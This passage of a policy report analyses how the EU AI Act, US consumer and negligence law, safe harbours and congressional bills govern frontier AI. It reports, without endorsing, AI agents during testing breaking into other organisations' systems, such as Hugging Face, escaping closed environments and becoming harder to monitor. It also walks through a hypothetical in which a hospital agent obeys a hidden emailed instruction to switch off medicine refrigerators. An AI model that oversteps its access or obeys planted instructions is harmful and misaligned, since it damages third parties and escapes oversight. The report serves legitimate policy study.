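The European Union's AI Act is a binding law that gives companies that build general-purpose AI models a short list of broad duties. The Act relies on a voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign, to describe how to carry out those duties. According to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, most governments had responded to AI with ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, while the EU chose binding rules. The EU's experience is useful for judging whether binding rules keep up with the technology better than voluntary ones.

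The Act also bans some uses of AI, requires labels on deepfakes and regulates "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Most of these rules concern how people use AI, while the rules for general-purpose models apply to the companies that train them.

### What developers must do

A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. *Article 53*, on the European Commission's website, gives four duties to any company that offers one in the EU:

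- keep records of how it trained and tested the model, and give them to regulators on request
- tell businesses that build products on the model what it can and can't do
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data, using an official template

A company that releases a model's weights and design under a free licence is exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk".

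Systemic risk means the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists examples, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *Article 55*, which the website RGPD reproduces, adds duties for the developers of these models. They must test the models with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attacks, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

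Under *Article 51*, the Commission presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Engineers often estimate this number by multiplying a model's weights by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training text, and then by six. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from July 2024, has 405 billion weights and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

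6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is nearly four times the EU threshold but well under the 10²⁶ threshold in the American state laws, so the EU's rules cover considerably more models.

A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after a model reaches the threshold, or after learning that it will. Article 52 lets the developer argue that its model is unusually harmless for its size. It also lets the Commission designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. This power is a sensible way to deal with efficiently trained models like DeepSeek's R1.

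### How the code fits into the law

The Act's duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks doesn't specify which tests to run, so the code fills in the detail. Independent experts drafted it, with comments from companies, academics and campaign groups. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third applies only to models with systemic risk.

The safety chapter resembles the frontier safety frameworks that companies write for themselves. A signatory must define levels of risk, decide which ones are unacceptable and explain what it will do before a model reaches them. It must send a report on each new model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The chapter also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

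A company that signs the code can use it to show compliance with the Act, at least until a European standard replaces the code. The Commission must also take the company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. But signing doesn't protect a company from investigation. The Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed.

A company that doesn't sign the code still has every duty in the Act. It must show the Commission that it has "alternative adequate means" of complying, a phrase the Act leaves undefined. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler draws on experience as a lawyer representing developers and interprets the phrase to mean that the AI Office expects a company either to sign the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If that is right, a non-signer would have to address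 the same subjects as a signer and also prove that its own method is good enough.

Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports which of the main developers signed:

| Company | Decision on the code | How it must show compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | Signed | By following the code |
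| xAI | Signed only the safety and security chapter | By following that chapter, and by its own methods for transparency and copyright |
| Meta | Refused | By its own methods throughout |

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. If the code does go far beyond the Act, Meta could meet its legal duties with less work than the signatories. But if the AI Office judges everyone by the code, as Mätzler's account suggests, Meta gained very little by refusing to sign.

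This arrangement gives companies a much stronger reason to join than the White House accord does, because a company that declined the accord does not have to prove anything to anyone.

### What the Commission can do

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission had to wait another year for the power to enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, it has had four main powers:

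1. Request information and documents. If a company ignores a first request, the Commission can send another, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine.
2. Evaluate a model, and require the company to provide access for this purpose.
3. Request changes. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a company to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk. It can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
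4. Impose a fine for a deliberate or negligent breach.

*Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of annual turnover is about 11 days of revenue. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum EU fine is $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. In the earlier example, where skipping a test gained that developer about $15 million, a $600 million fine would deter it if the chance of paying were above roughly 2.6%. Actual fines may be far lower, because the Commission must keep them proportionate to the breach.

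A company can also be liable for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. These powers address detection, the main weakness of California's SB 53. As written, the Act has all four parts of enforcement.

The AI Act also gives companies safeguards that Anthropic lacked when the US Commerce Department restricted its models in June. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These protections take time, so a fine is a poor way to stop a dangerous model quickly. A request to withdraw the model would be faster, although the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first.

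In practice, the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions with developers, which the European Commission describes as its "first tool of choice". The Commission told developers that this would not change in August. Such discussions could work well if a company has misunderstood a rule, but they are less reassuring if it understands the rule and does not want to follow it.

The office is also small for the job. A Commission official told Soares that it had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff, if the 2027 budget allows. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, the organisation that graded companies' safety frameworks, wants the office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models.

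More staff would help the office check what companies tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to verify claims about computing power and test results itself. The Commission already has the legal power to evaluate models, so it mainly needs expertise and equipment.

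### How far the law fell behind

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. Those rules took effect 976 days after ChatGPT's launch, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them 1,341 days after the launch.

NIST published its voluntary generative AI profile on day 604, about a year before the EU's duties and two years before the EU's penalties. This timing supports the defenders of soft law, but companies have been free to ignore the profile since its release.

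The documents that companies needed to follow the Act were also late. The code was due by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July, 69 days late and 23 days before the duties began. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026) announced guidance on labelling AI content 13 days before companies had to start labelling it.

Late technical standards caused a bigger delay. The Act relies on European standards bodies to work out how a company should test a high-risk system, and they missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025. The EU responded with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk rules. Its preamble cites the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The EU published the law on 24 July 2026, nine days before many of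 the high-risk rules would have taken effect.

| Rules | Original date | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | In force, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Labels for chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | In force, though older systems had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
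| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on systems that make non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material | Not in the 2024 Act | In force since 2 December 2026 |

The EU postponed the high-risk rules because the people who had to prepare for them weren't ready, not because the rules no longer fitted current systems, so the delay isn't a clear case of lag. The effect on someone unfairly rejected by hiring software is much the same, though, because until December 2027 only older laws, such as those against discrimination, will apply.

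The new ban is better evidence that the law lags behind the technology. Legislators wrote the Act's list of prohibited practices in 2024 and needed to add to it within two years. The EU said it was responding to developments since it adopted the Act, including the widespread use of "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people.

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and the Council of member governments adopted it 231 days later. NIST took 270 days to produce its profile. So a legislature can amend a statute about as fast as a good voluntary process moves, at least when it faces a deadline that almost nobody wants to meet. It probably helped that much of the Omnibus eased companies' obligations. For instance, it replaced a duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a duty to support their learning.

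#### The year without penalties

There is also some evidence of non-compliance from the twelve months when the duties applied but the penalties did not. The duty to publish a summary of training data was clear, and developers had an official template to fill in. Yet many provided only sketchy information or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In August 2026, the AI Office sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said these companies had either not published the completed template or not answered informal enquiries.

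Some of these companies may have had a valid reason, since models released before August 2025 don't have to comply until August 2027. But that is unlikely to explain every missing summary. For a year, this part of the Act worked much like a voluntary framework, and many companies treated it as one.

### Updating the rules without a new statute

Amending the Act is one way to keep it current. The other ways leave more of the work to regulators and outside experts.

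| Method | Who makes the change | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | Experts and companies, with the AI Office | The practical steps for meeting a duty |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies | Technical methods, which a regulator must presume to be sufficient |
| Delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The computing threshold, the criteria for designating models and the required contents of documentation |
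| Amending law | Parliament and the Council | Anything in the Act |

A delegated act is a rule the Commission writes under a power granted by the legislature. Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object. The Act requires the Commission to adjust the computing threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect advances such as more efficient algorithms. Two years after the Act came into force, the threshold was still 10²⁵.

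If the threshold stays fixed, it will gradually catch models that are no longer near the frontier, because developers keep using more computing power to train their largest models. This burdens those models' developers but does not reduce public protection. More efficient training, however, may allow a dangerous model to fall below the threshold. The Commission can designate such a model only if it knows about it, and the developer has no duty to notify it of a model that does not meet the Act's criteria.

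The division of labour between the Act and the code seems to have worked better than a single detailed statute would have. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks covers agents, even though legislators wrote it when most people knew AI as a chatbot. Virkkunen could therefore argue that the existing rules were adequate for rogue agents, as The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reported in October. The general outline of NIST's framework has lasted for the same reason, but a European regulator, unlike NIST, can demand evidence of how a company used its discretion.

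### Objections from industry and Washington

In July 2025, the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked the EU to pause the Act for two years. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules would hold European companies back. The Commission refused, but four months later it proposed postponing the high-risk rules while leaving the duties for general-purpose models in place.

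The executives had a fair point about the high-risk rules, since companies can't follow standards that don't exist. Their case was weaker for general-purpose models, because the code had just been finished, and Mistral AI signed it.

xAI accepted the safety chapter but complained that the rest of the code would harm innovation and that its copyright provisions went too far. This objection can't be dismissed as opposition to all regulation. But copyright compliance is a duty under the Act, so xAI's quarrel is partly with the law.

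The US government's objection is more political. In 2026, the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, a separate competition law. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with severe consequences. Most developers of the largest models are American, so almost any significant fine under the AI Act could provoke the same reaction. A group of researchers and civil society organisations had already urged the Commission to use its penalties where appropriate, arguing that the system's credibility depended on it. They are probably right, but the Commission would have to negotiate any tariffs the US imposed in response.

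Some small European companies complained that the EU was doing too little. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents them, said Europe had met the first reported break-in by an autonomous agent with "silence".

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. It asked the most advanced developers how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. Virkkunen didn't name the companies at the time.

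*KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that, by 9 October, the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. The demand is a small example of what enforcement adds, because under a voluntary arrangement an official who receives an inadequate answer can only ask again.

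The Commission asked for further details in November. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that these could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies, and the Commission had not announced a formal investigation by 6 December.

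Judging by Euractiv's coverage, OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act. The Commission therefore had a formal account from the company, though notifying the EU does not amount to admitting that the Act required it. California officials decided that the same breach did not have to be reported under SB 53.

### Whether the Act covers tests before release

Both companies' incidents happened during testing, which some lawyers think puts them outside the Commission's authority. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. According to *Recital 25*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, this exclusion is meant to respect scientific freedom and avoid undermining research. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exception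 for models in research and prototyping. If a model doesn't yet meet that definition, its developer has no duties for the Commission to enforce.

The Commission has several possible replies:

- Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. That word would have very little purpose if the Act ignored everything before release.
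- Developers must notify the Commission once they know that a model will reach the computing threshold, which can happen during training.
- The exclusion doesn't apply to testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into another company's servers is certainly in the real world.
- The exclusion covers testing before release. If a company was testing a model that it already sold in the EU, the argument would be much weaker.

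The first reply is the most persuasive. Bloomberg's sources suggested something similar, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. But a defence lawyer could answer that Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market, and that the developer must then consider risks left over from development. The third reply has a flaw too. The companies intended to test their agents in closed environments, and a court might decide that an accidental escape doesn't turn a laboratory test into a real-world one.

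Even if the Act applies, the Commission would need to show a systemic risk to the EU. Hugging Face is an American company, which may be why the Commission asked which European organisations the incidents had affected.

If the lawyers who favour the exemption are right, the Act has the same kind of gap as SB 53. The Act's drafters were mainly worried about what a model would do after release, but the most serious incident so far happened before release. The Commission couldn't fix this with a delegated act, because its power to adopt one doesn't cover the exemption. It couldn't rely on the code either, because a fine requires a breach of the Act, even though the signatories promised to manage risks throughout a model's development. Parliament and the Council would have to change the law to close the gap.

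## Lawsuits, consumer protection law and safe harbours

State attorneys general in the United States can act before a legislature closes gaps like this one. Every state has a law against deceptive business practices, and people harmed by a company's carelessness can sue it for negligence. These laws are much older than generative AI and set no tests for it. But a court can treat a voluntary framework as evidence of what a careful company would have done, and a company's own safety promises as evidence that it misled people. In September 2026, Florida tried to extend these laws much further when it asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards.

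### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. Florida's complaint is mostly about ChatGPT's effects on the people who use it. The state alleges that the chatbot advised mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and collected children's data without their parents' consent. It makes ten claims:

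| Kind of claim | Number | What Florida has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair, unconscionable or deceptive business practices | 4 | For deception, that OpenAI was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, to the consumer's detriment |
| Negligence and gross negligence | 2 | That OpenAI was careless and that this caused harm |
| Product liability | 2 | That ChatGPT has a defective design or lacks adequate warnings |
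| Fraudulent misrepresentation | 1 | That people relied on false assurances that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers |
| Public nuisance | 1 | That OpenAI's conduct harms public health or the community |

The case soon moved to a federal court. In July, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (Breckenridge, 2026) reported that Florida wanted it returned to state court. The judge sent it back on about 10 September, ruling that state consumer claims do not fall under federal jurisdiction merely because they rely on a breach of federal law, according to *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026). Florida had cited a federal children's privacy law to show that OpenAI's data collection was unfair. The ruling suggests that a state can use a federal standard and still keep the case in its own courts, although the two sides took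 more than three months to settle which court would hear this one.

On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, describes what he wants the court to do:

- stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards
- keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT
- stop OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent
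- stop it from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy
- restrict the chatbot's human-like manner and its habit of prolonging conversations

The first request is new. In June, Florida asked for penalties, damages and an end to the practices it considered unlawful, but not for a halt to development. Uthmeier now relies heavily on the year's incidents involving AI agents, including the Hugging Face breach, an attack on the RubyGems coding service and an agent's access to an Australian health statistics portal. He also cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour by models. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that most of the cases investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

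Uthmeier argues that OpenAI's leaders have already endorsed the restraint he is asking for and "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". OpenAI had recently paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. An injunction would turn that pause into a duty that OpenAI couldn't end on its own.

In a brief public response, an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that safe development starts with what companies do themselves, and that OpenAI wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". The reply has merit because, in the two-firm game, a firm that prefers mutual restraint still loses out if it alone has to hold back. Altman had supported a slowdown by the whole industry, but Florida is asking the court to restrain only OpenAI.

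The request has two other weaknesses. Florida's courts normally grant a temporary injunction only to a party that will probably win its case and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. Florida's claims are about consumers in Florida, but the hacked companies were victims of tests unrelated to selling them a chatbot. Uthmeier also has to explain why a claim about misleading advertisements justifies an order about training models in California.

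The other difficulty is the safeguards themselves. Florida's motion asks for them to be "third-party approved" (quoted in Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development*, 2026). A judge without technical staff would have to decide who can approve them and by what standard. The obvious solution would be to point to an existing document, such as NIST's guidance or OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework, which would then bind OpenAI even though it wasn't written as a court order.

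In mid-November, Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) listed both the suit and the motion as under deliberation. By then, Florida had already waited seven weeks for an order it considers urgent.

### When a broken promise is a deceptive practice

Florida's deception claim shows how consumer law can be used to enforce a voluntary promise. OpenAI's reportedly rushed testing of GPT-4o did not clearly break the White House commitments, which set no minimum testing period. Florida's claim does not depend on such a minimum, because it alleges that OpenAI falsely told the public that ChatGPT went through adequate safety testing. The state cites the company's Preparedness Framework, which it says called for extensive evaluation of high-risk systems by experts and outside auditors.

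A court would still have to decide whether this misled consumers. Few people read a frontier safety framework before they open a chatbot, so OpenAI can argue that nobody relied on it. An advertisement telling parents that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" is much easier to connect with a customer's decision, but much vaguer. The strongest case would involve a specific promise that customers knew about. xAI released Grok 4 without the test results it had specifically promised, but its customers may not have known about that promise.

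Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so the total penalty depends on how a court counts violations. It would take 100 of them to match the $1 million maximum for a single violation of California's SB 53. If a court treated one advertising campaign as one violation, the maximum would be $10,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted a million misled users separately, the maximum would be $10 billion.

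Consumer law can also help with detection. In August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) used the state's deceptive trade practices law to subpoena OpenAI about a July incident, without first having to prove a violation. California's SB 53 added no comparable power.

#### The FTC's precedent

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the national equivalent, Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive" practices. In a 2016 blog post, the FTC connected this law with voluntary NIST guidance, writing that the core functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework corresponded to lapses it had challenged in enforcement cases. The law firm Morrison Foerster cited the post when NIST published the AI RMF in 2023, and warned clients that regulators might judge their practices against NIST's documents.

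The precedent is limited because the FTC had accused companies of breaking the FTC Act, not of violating the Cybersecurity Framework. But the framework described many of the precautions they had neglected. A company could therefore read NIST's guidance as fair warning of what the FTC might object to, though following it would not guarantee that the FTC took no action.

The FTC's AI cases have mostly been against companies that overstated what their products can do. Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, cites the cases against DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Evolv Technologies and Workado. The FTC alleged, for instance, that Workado had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when testing showed it was 53% accurate on general writing. The advertised figure was what Sayyed calls an "express, falsifiable claim". Companies that publish safety frameworks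 can avoid making such claims by promising only to "consider" things, just as they can under the state laws.

#### What the FTC proposed in 2026

The FTC now emphasises what it calls the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. It proposed a policy statement on the subject on 1 July 2026 and took comments until the end of the month (Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026)). Under the proposal, the FTC would use Section 5 against companies that steer a system's answers towards undisclosed objectives, including ideological ones, instead of what users ask for or reasonably expect (Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026)).

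The proposed policy statement would extend deception law from what a company claims about its product to how it designs a model, according to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*. Because the statement would be guidance rather than a rule, the FTC would still have to prove each case under the statute. A model's "hallucinations", its confident falsehoods, would not by themselves raise a concern under Section 5, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026). Florida's claim about unreliable answers could still survive under that approach, because the state objects to OpenAI's advertising as well as to the errors.

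The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) could even penalise a company for following voluntary guidance. NIST's generative AI profile suggests actions to reduce harmful bias, and a developer might follow them by adjusting how its model answers certain questions without telling users. The FTC's statement warns that steering answers against consumers' reasonable expectations may be deceptive whatever the company's reason, including obeying a state law. A voluntary framework would be a weaker excuse than a statute. The developer could probably protect itself by telling users what it had done, since the FTC accepts that truthful statements about a model's aims may prevent deception.

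### The AI RMF in a negligence case

Negligence law applies even to a company that has promised nothing. The person suing has to prove that the company had a duty to take care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm.

Suppose a company sells hospitals an agent that reads suppliers' emails and controls the hospitals' medicine refrigerators. Someone sends one hospital's agent an email with a hidden instruction to turn the refrigerators off. The agent does so, and $400,000 worth of medicine spoils. The hospital sues the developer.

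To establish a duty, the hospital argues that the developer should have foreseen this kind of harm. In 2024, NIST's profile described hidden instructions as a way of attacking models, so the developer would struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

**Breach.** The hospital shows that the developer never ran the adversarial tests that NIST suggests. The AI RMF does not bind the developer, but a judge or jury may treat it as evidence of what a reasonable company does. They may also compare the cost of the test with the harm it would have prevented. Learned Hand, an American judge, expressed this comparison as a formula in 1947. In a simple version, skipping a precaution is careless if

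*B* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *L* is the loss, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of that loss without the precaution and with it. If the test costs $20,000 and reduces the chance of a $400,000 loss from 10% to 2%, it prevents an expected loss of $32,000. The developer should have run it.

To prove causation, the hospital must show that the test would more likely than not have prevented the loss. With these numbers, the test would have prevented eight out of ten such losses, so the hospital can meet this standard.

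**Damage.** The spoiled medicines are damaged property, which courts routinely compensate. A hospital that had lost only expected profits would have a harder time.

The developer has a much better defence if it ran the test, found that the agent obeyed 3% of hidden instructions and released the agent anyway. Because the profile sets no pass mark, the hospital would need an expert witness to argue that 3% was unreasonable. NIST's guidance is therefore much weaker evidence against a company that took inadequate precautions than against one that took none.

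Causation can defeat a claim even when the company was careless. Suppose the test costs $10,000 and reduces the chance of loss from 10% to 6%. Skipping it is still careless, because it would prevent an expected loss of $16,000. But the test would have prevented only four in ten losses, so any given loss would probably have happened anyway. The hospital and every other hospital in the same position would probably recover nothing, although the developer's carelessness caused 40% of their losses. A developer that understood this would have no financial reason to run the test.

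Real cases are harder because most of these numbers are unknown and people come between the model and the harm. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT is not a product, as Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports. The second argument would defeat a product liability claim but not necessarily a negligence claim. The victims' families also have to deal with free speech law, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes one plaintiff's argument that the First Amendment does not protect what OpenAI did. An agent that switches off a refrigerator or breaks into a server raises fewer of these problems, because it acts directly and nobody would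 call the result speech.

### Safe harbours

In the hospital example, following the AI RMF is only evidence, and a jury could still find against a developer that had followed it carefully. A safe harbour offers more certain protection because the legislature decides in advance that a company following a named standard has a defence. This gives companies a reason to adopt guidance they could otherwise ignore.

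Colorado and Texas both cited NIST in their AI laws in this way. Colorado's 2024 act, as first passed, gave a defence to a company that discovered and fixed its own violation and otherwise followed the latest version of the AI RMF or a comparable framework. Lawmakers later changed the act, which the FTC described as "recently revised" in its July 2026 statement, so the original wording shows how a safe harbour works but is not a reliable guide to a company's current legal position.

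The Texas law, passed in 2025, was more specific. It offered a defence to a company that found a violation through internal review, if the company substantially complied with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework.

Laws refer to the "latest" or "most recent" version so that they can stay current without being amended whenever NIST publishes a new edition. This helps only if NIST publishes one, and it hasn't replaced the 2024 profile. The draft SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 succeeds the AI RMF, not the profile, so finishing it would not automatically update a defence that refers to the profile.

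A generous safe harbour can also discourage precautions that the guidance leaves out. Suppose a second test, which the 2024 profile doesn't include, checks what the refrigerator agent does when it runs unattended for hours. This test also costs $20,000 and prevents an expected loss of $32,000. A developer that is liable for the loss saves $12,000 by running the test. If following the profile fully protects the developer from liability, the hospital bears the loss instead, and the developer saves $20,000 by skipping the test.

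Legislatures can reduce this problem by letting a safe harbour expire unless someone confirms that the guidance is still adequate, or by withholding it when a company knew about a danger that the guidance didn't cover. They could also make compliance create a presumption of reasonable care, which the other side can overcome with good evidence. Each change makes the defence less certain, so companies have less reason to follow the guidance. That seems acceptable, because a company that knows its agent is dangerous shouldn't be able to defend itself with a document written for chatbots.

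The FTC adds another uncertainty by arguing in its proposal that federal law overrides state AI laws where they push companies to suppress accurate answers. It gives Colorado's act as an example. The International Center for Law & Economics objects that the usual grounds for such pre-emption "fit poorly with the FTC Act". Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* also finds that the FTC barely argues for pre-emption. Companies should not count on the proposal to free them from state law. If the argument did succeed, the affected state duties would disappear, and companies would have less reason to seek the protection of a NIST framework.

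### Supervisors and buyers

Some organisations, most clearly banks, can insist on precautions before anyone sues. In late 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for assessing how banks use AI. The framework applies mainly to generative AI and agents, and covers sixteen subjects, including testing, cybersecurity, human oversight and outside suppliers.

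The OCC advises examiners to expect stronger controls where a failure would do more harm, however simple the technology. For example, a basic agent that can make payments may need more restrictions than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. For agents, potential harm is a more useful test than a computing threshold, and it should stay useful for longer.

Much of the OCC's wording is as soft as NIST's. The OCC describes its considerations as illustrative and doesn't require banks to define a separate appetite for AI risk. Unlike NIST, though, the agency can already detect failures and act on them. Its examiners can ask a bank for its test results, return to check whether it has fixed a problem and refer a serious failure for enforcement. Because the framework covers suppliers, banks also have a reason to ask developers for evidence, even though the OCC doesn't supervise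 most of those developers.

The OCC calls the document a "living document" and intends to update it regularly. It prepared the text with AI's help, and staff then reviewed and approved it. That may speed up revisions, but examiners will also have to learn to judge systems that change between visits.

Government agencies have similar influence when they buy AI, because the largest developers want to sell to them, although no developer has to. In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, monitor it afterwards and stop using systems that did not meet the office's minimum practices. A companion memorandum covered how agencies should buy AI. An agency can write such practices into a contract, and a supplier that ignores them can lose the work.

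This influence is limited to what the contract covers. A buyer can demand evidence about the product it receives, but it may have no right to inspect an experimental agent in the developer's laboratory, where the Hugging Face breach began.

### Liability for risks that nobody wrote down

Lawsuits are slow, and they usually begin after someone has suffered harm. An injunction can prevent future harm, but a judge who has to decide quickly will know less about the technology than the company does.

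Supporters of liability can reply that it doesn't require a regulator to foresee the danger. The classic American example is the tugboat case *The T.J. Hooper*. In 1928, two tugs lost the barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. They had no working radios, so they missed the weather warnings that would have sent them to shelter. No statute required radios, and most tug owners didn't provide them. Learned Hand's court still held the owner liable in 1932, and Hand wrote that a whole industry may have "unduly lagged" in adopting new equipment.

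An AI developer could lose in the same way even if it had followed all of NIST's guidance and done what its competitors did. This makes negligence law less likely to fall behind the technology than a statute with a fixed list of duties. It also gives companies a reason to look for new dangers themselves, unless a safe harbour removes that reason.

The Hugging Face breach fell outside SB 53's reporting rules and may fall outside the EU's AI Act, but neither gap would matter much in a negligence case. A victim would have to show that OpenAI was careless in containing its agents and that this caused a loss. NIST's October practices for handling agent incidents came too late to show what a reasonable developer would have done in the summer, but NIST's older cybersecurity guidance was already available. The UN panel's finding that people had overlooked basic security practices would also help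 the victim.

Liability works less well for the largest risks because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a developer with $20 billion in assets takes a risk that could cause $200 billion in damage, it stands to lose only a tenth of what others would. Insurance could help if an insurer demanded better precautions in return for covering more of the damage, but that coverage would also have a limit. A lawsuit over a moderate accident may compensate the victim adequately and make the next developer more careful, but after a catastrophe the company might no longer exist to pay, and there might be little damage that a court could repair.

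## Bills in Congress for mandatory review, shutdown powers or a ban

Several bills in Congress would let the federal government test an AI model before release, order a company to shut it down or forbid the company to build it. The government could then act before a dangerous model hurts someone, whereas a court usually learns about the model afterwards. None of the bills had become law by early December 2026, and any that fail to pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

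| Sponsors and bill | What it would require | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Warner, Secure A.I. Development Act | Give the NSA a model 21 days before release | Introduced in July 2026 |
| Warner, AI Risk Management and Security Act | Give the government access 45 days before release | Blocked in the Senate on 29 September |
| Kennedy, AI Emergency Button Act | Build in a way to shut a model down | Blocked in the Senate on 16 September |
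| Lieu and Moran, AI Kill Switch Act | Build in a shutdown and obey federal orders to use it | Introduced in the House on 23 July |
| Hawley and Blumenthal, AI Risk Evaluation Act | Submit a model for federal testing before selling it | Sponsors sought a vote in September |
| Sanders and Casar, Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause advanced development and never build superintelligence | Unveiled on 23 September |

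### Warner's bills on early access

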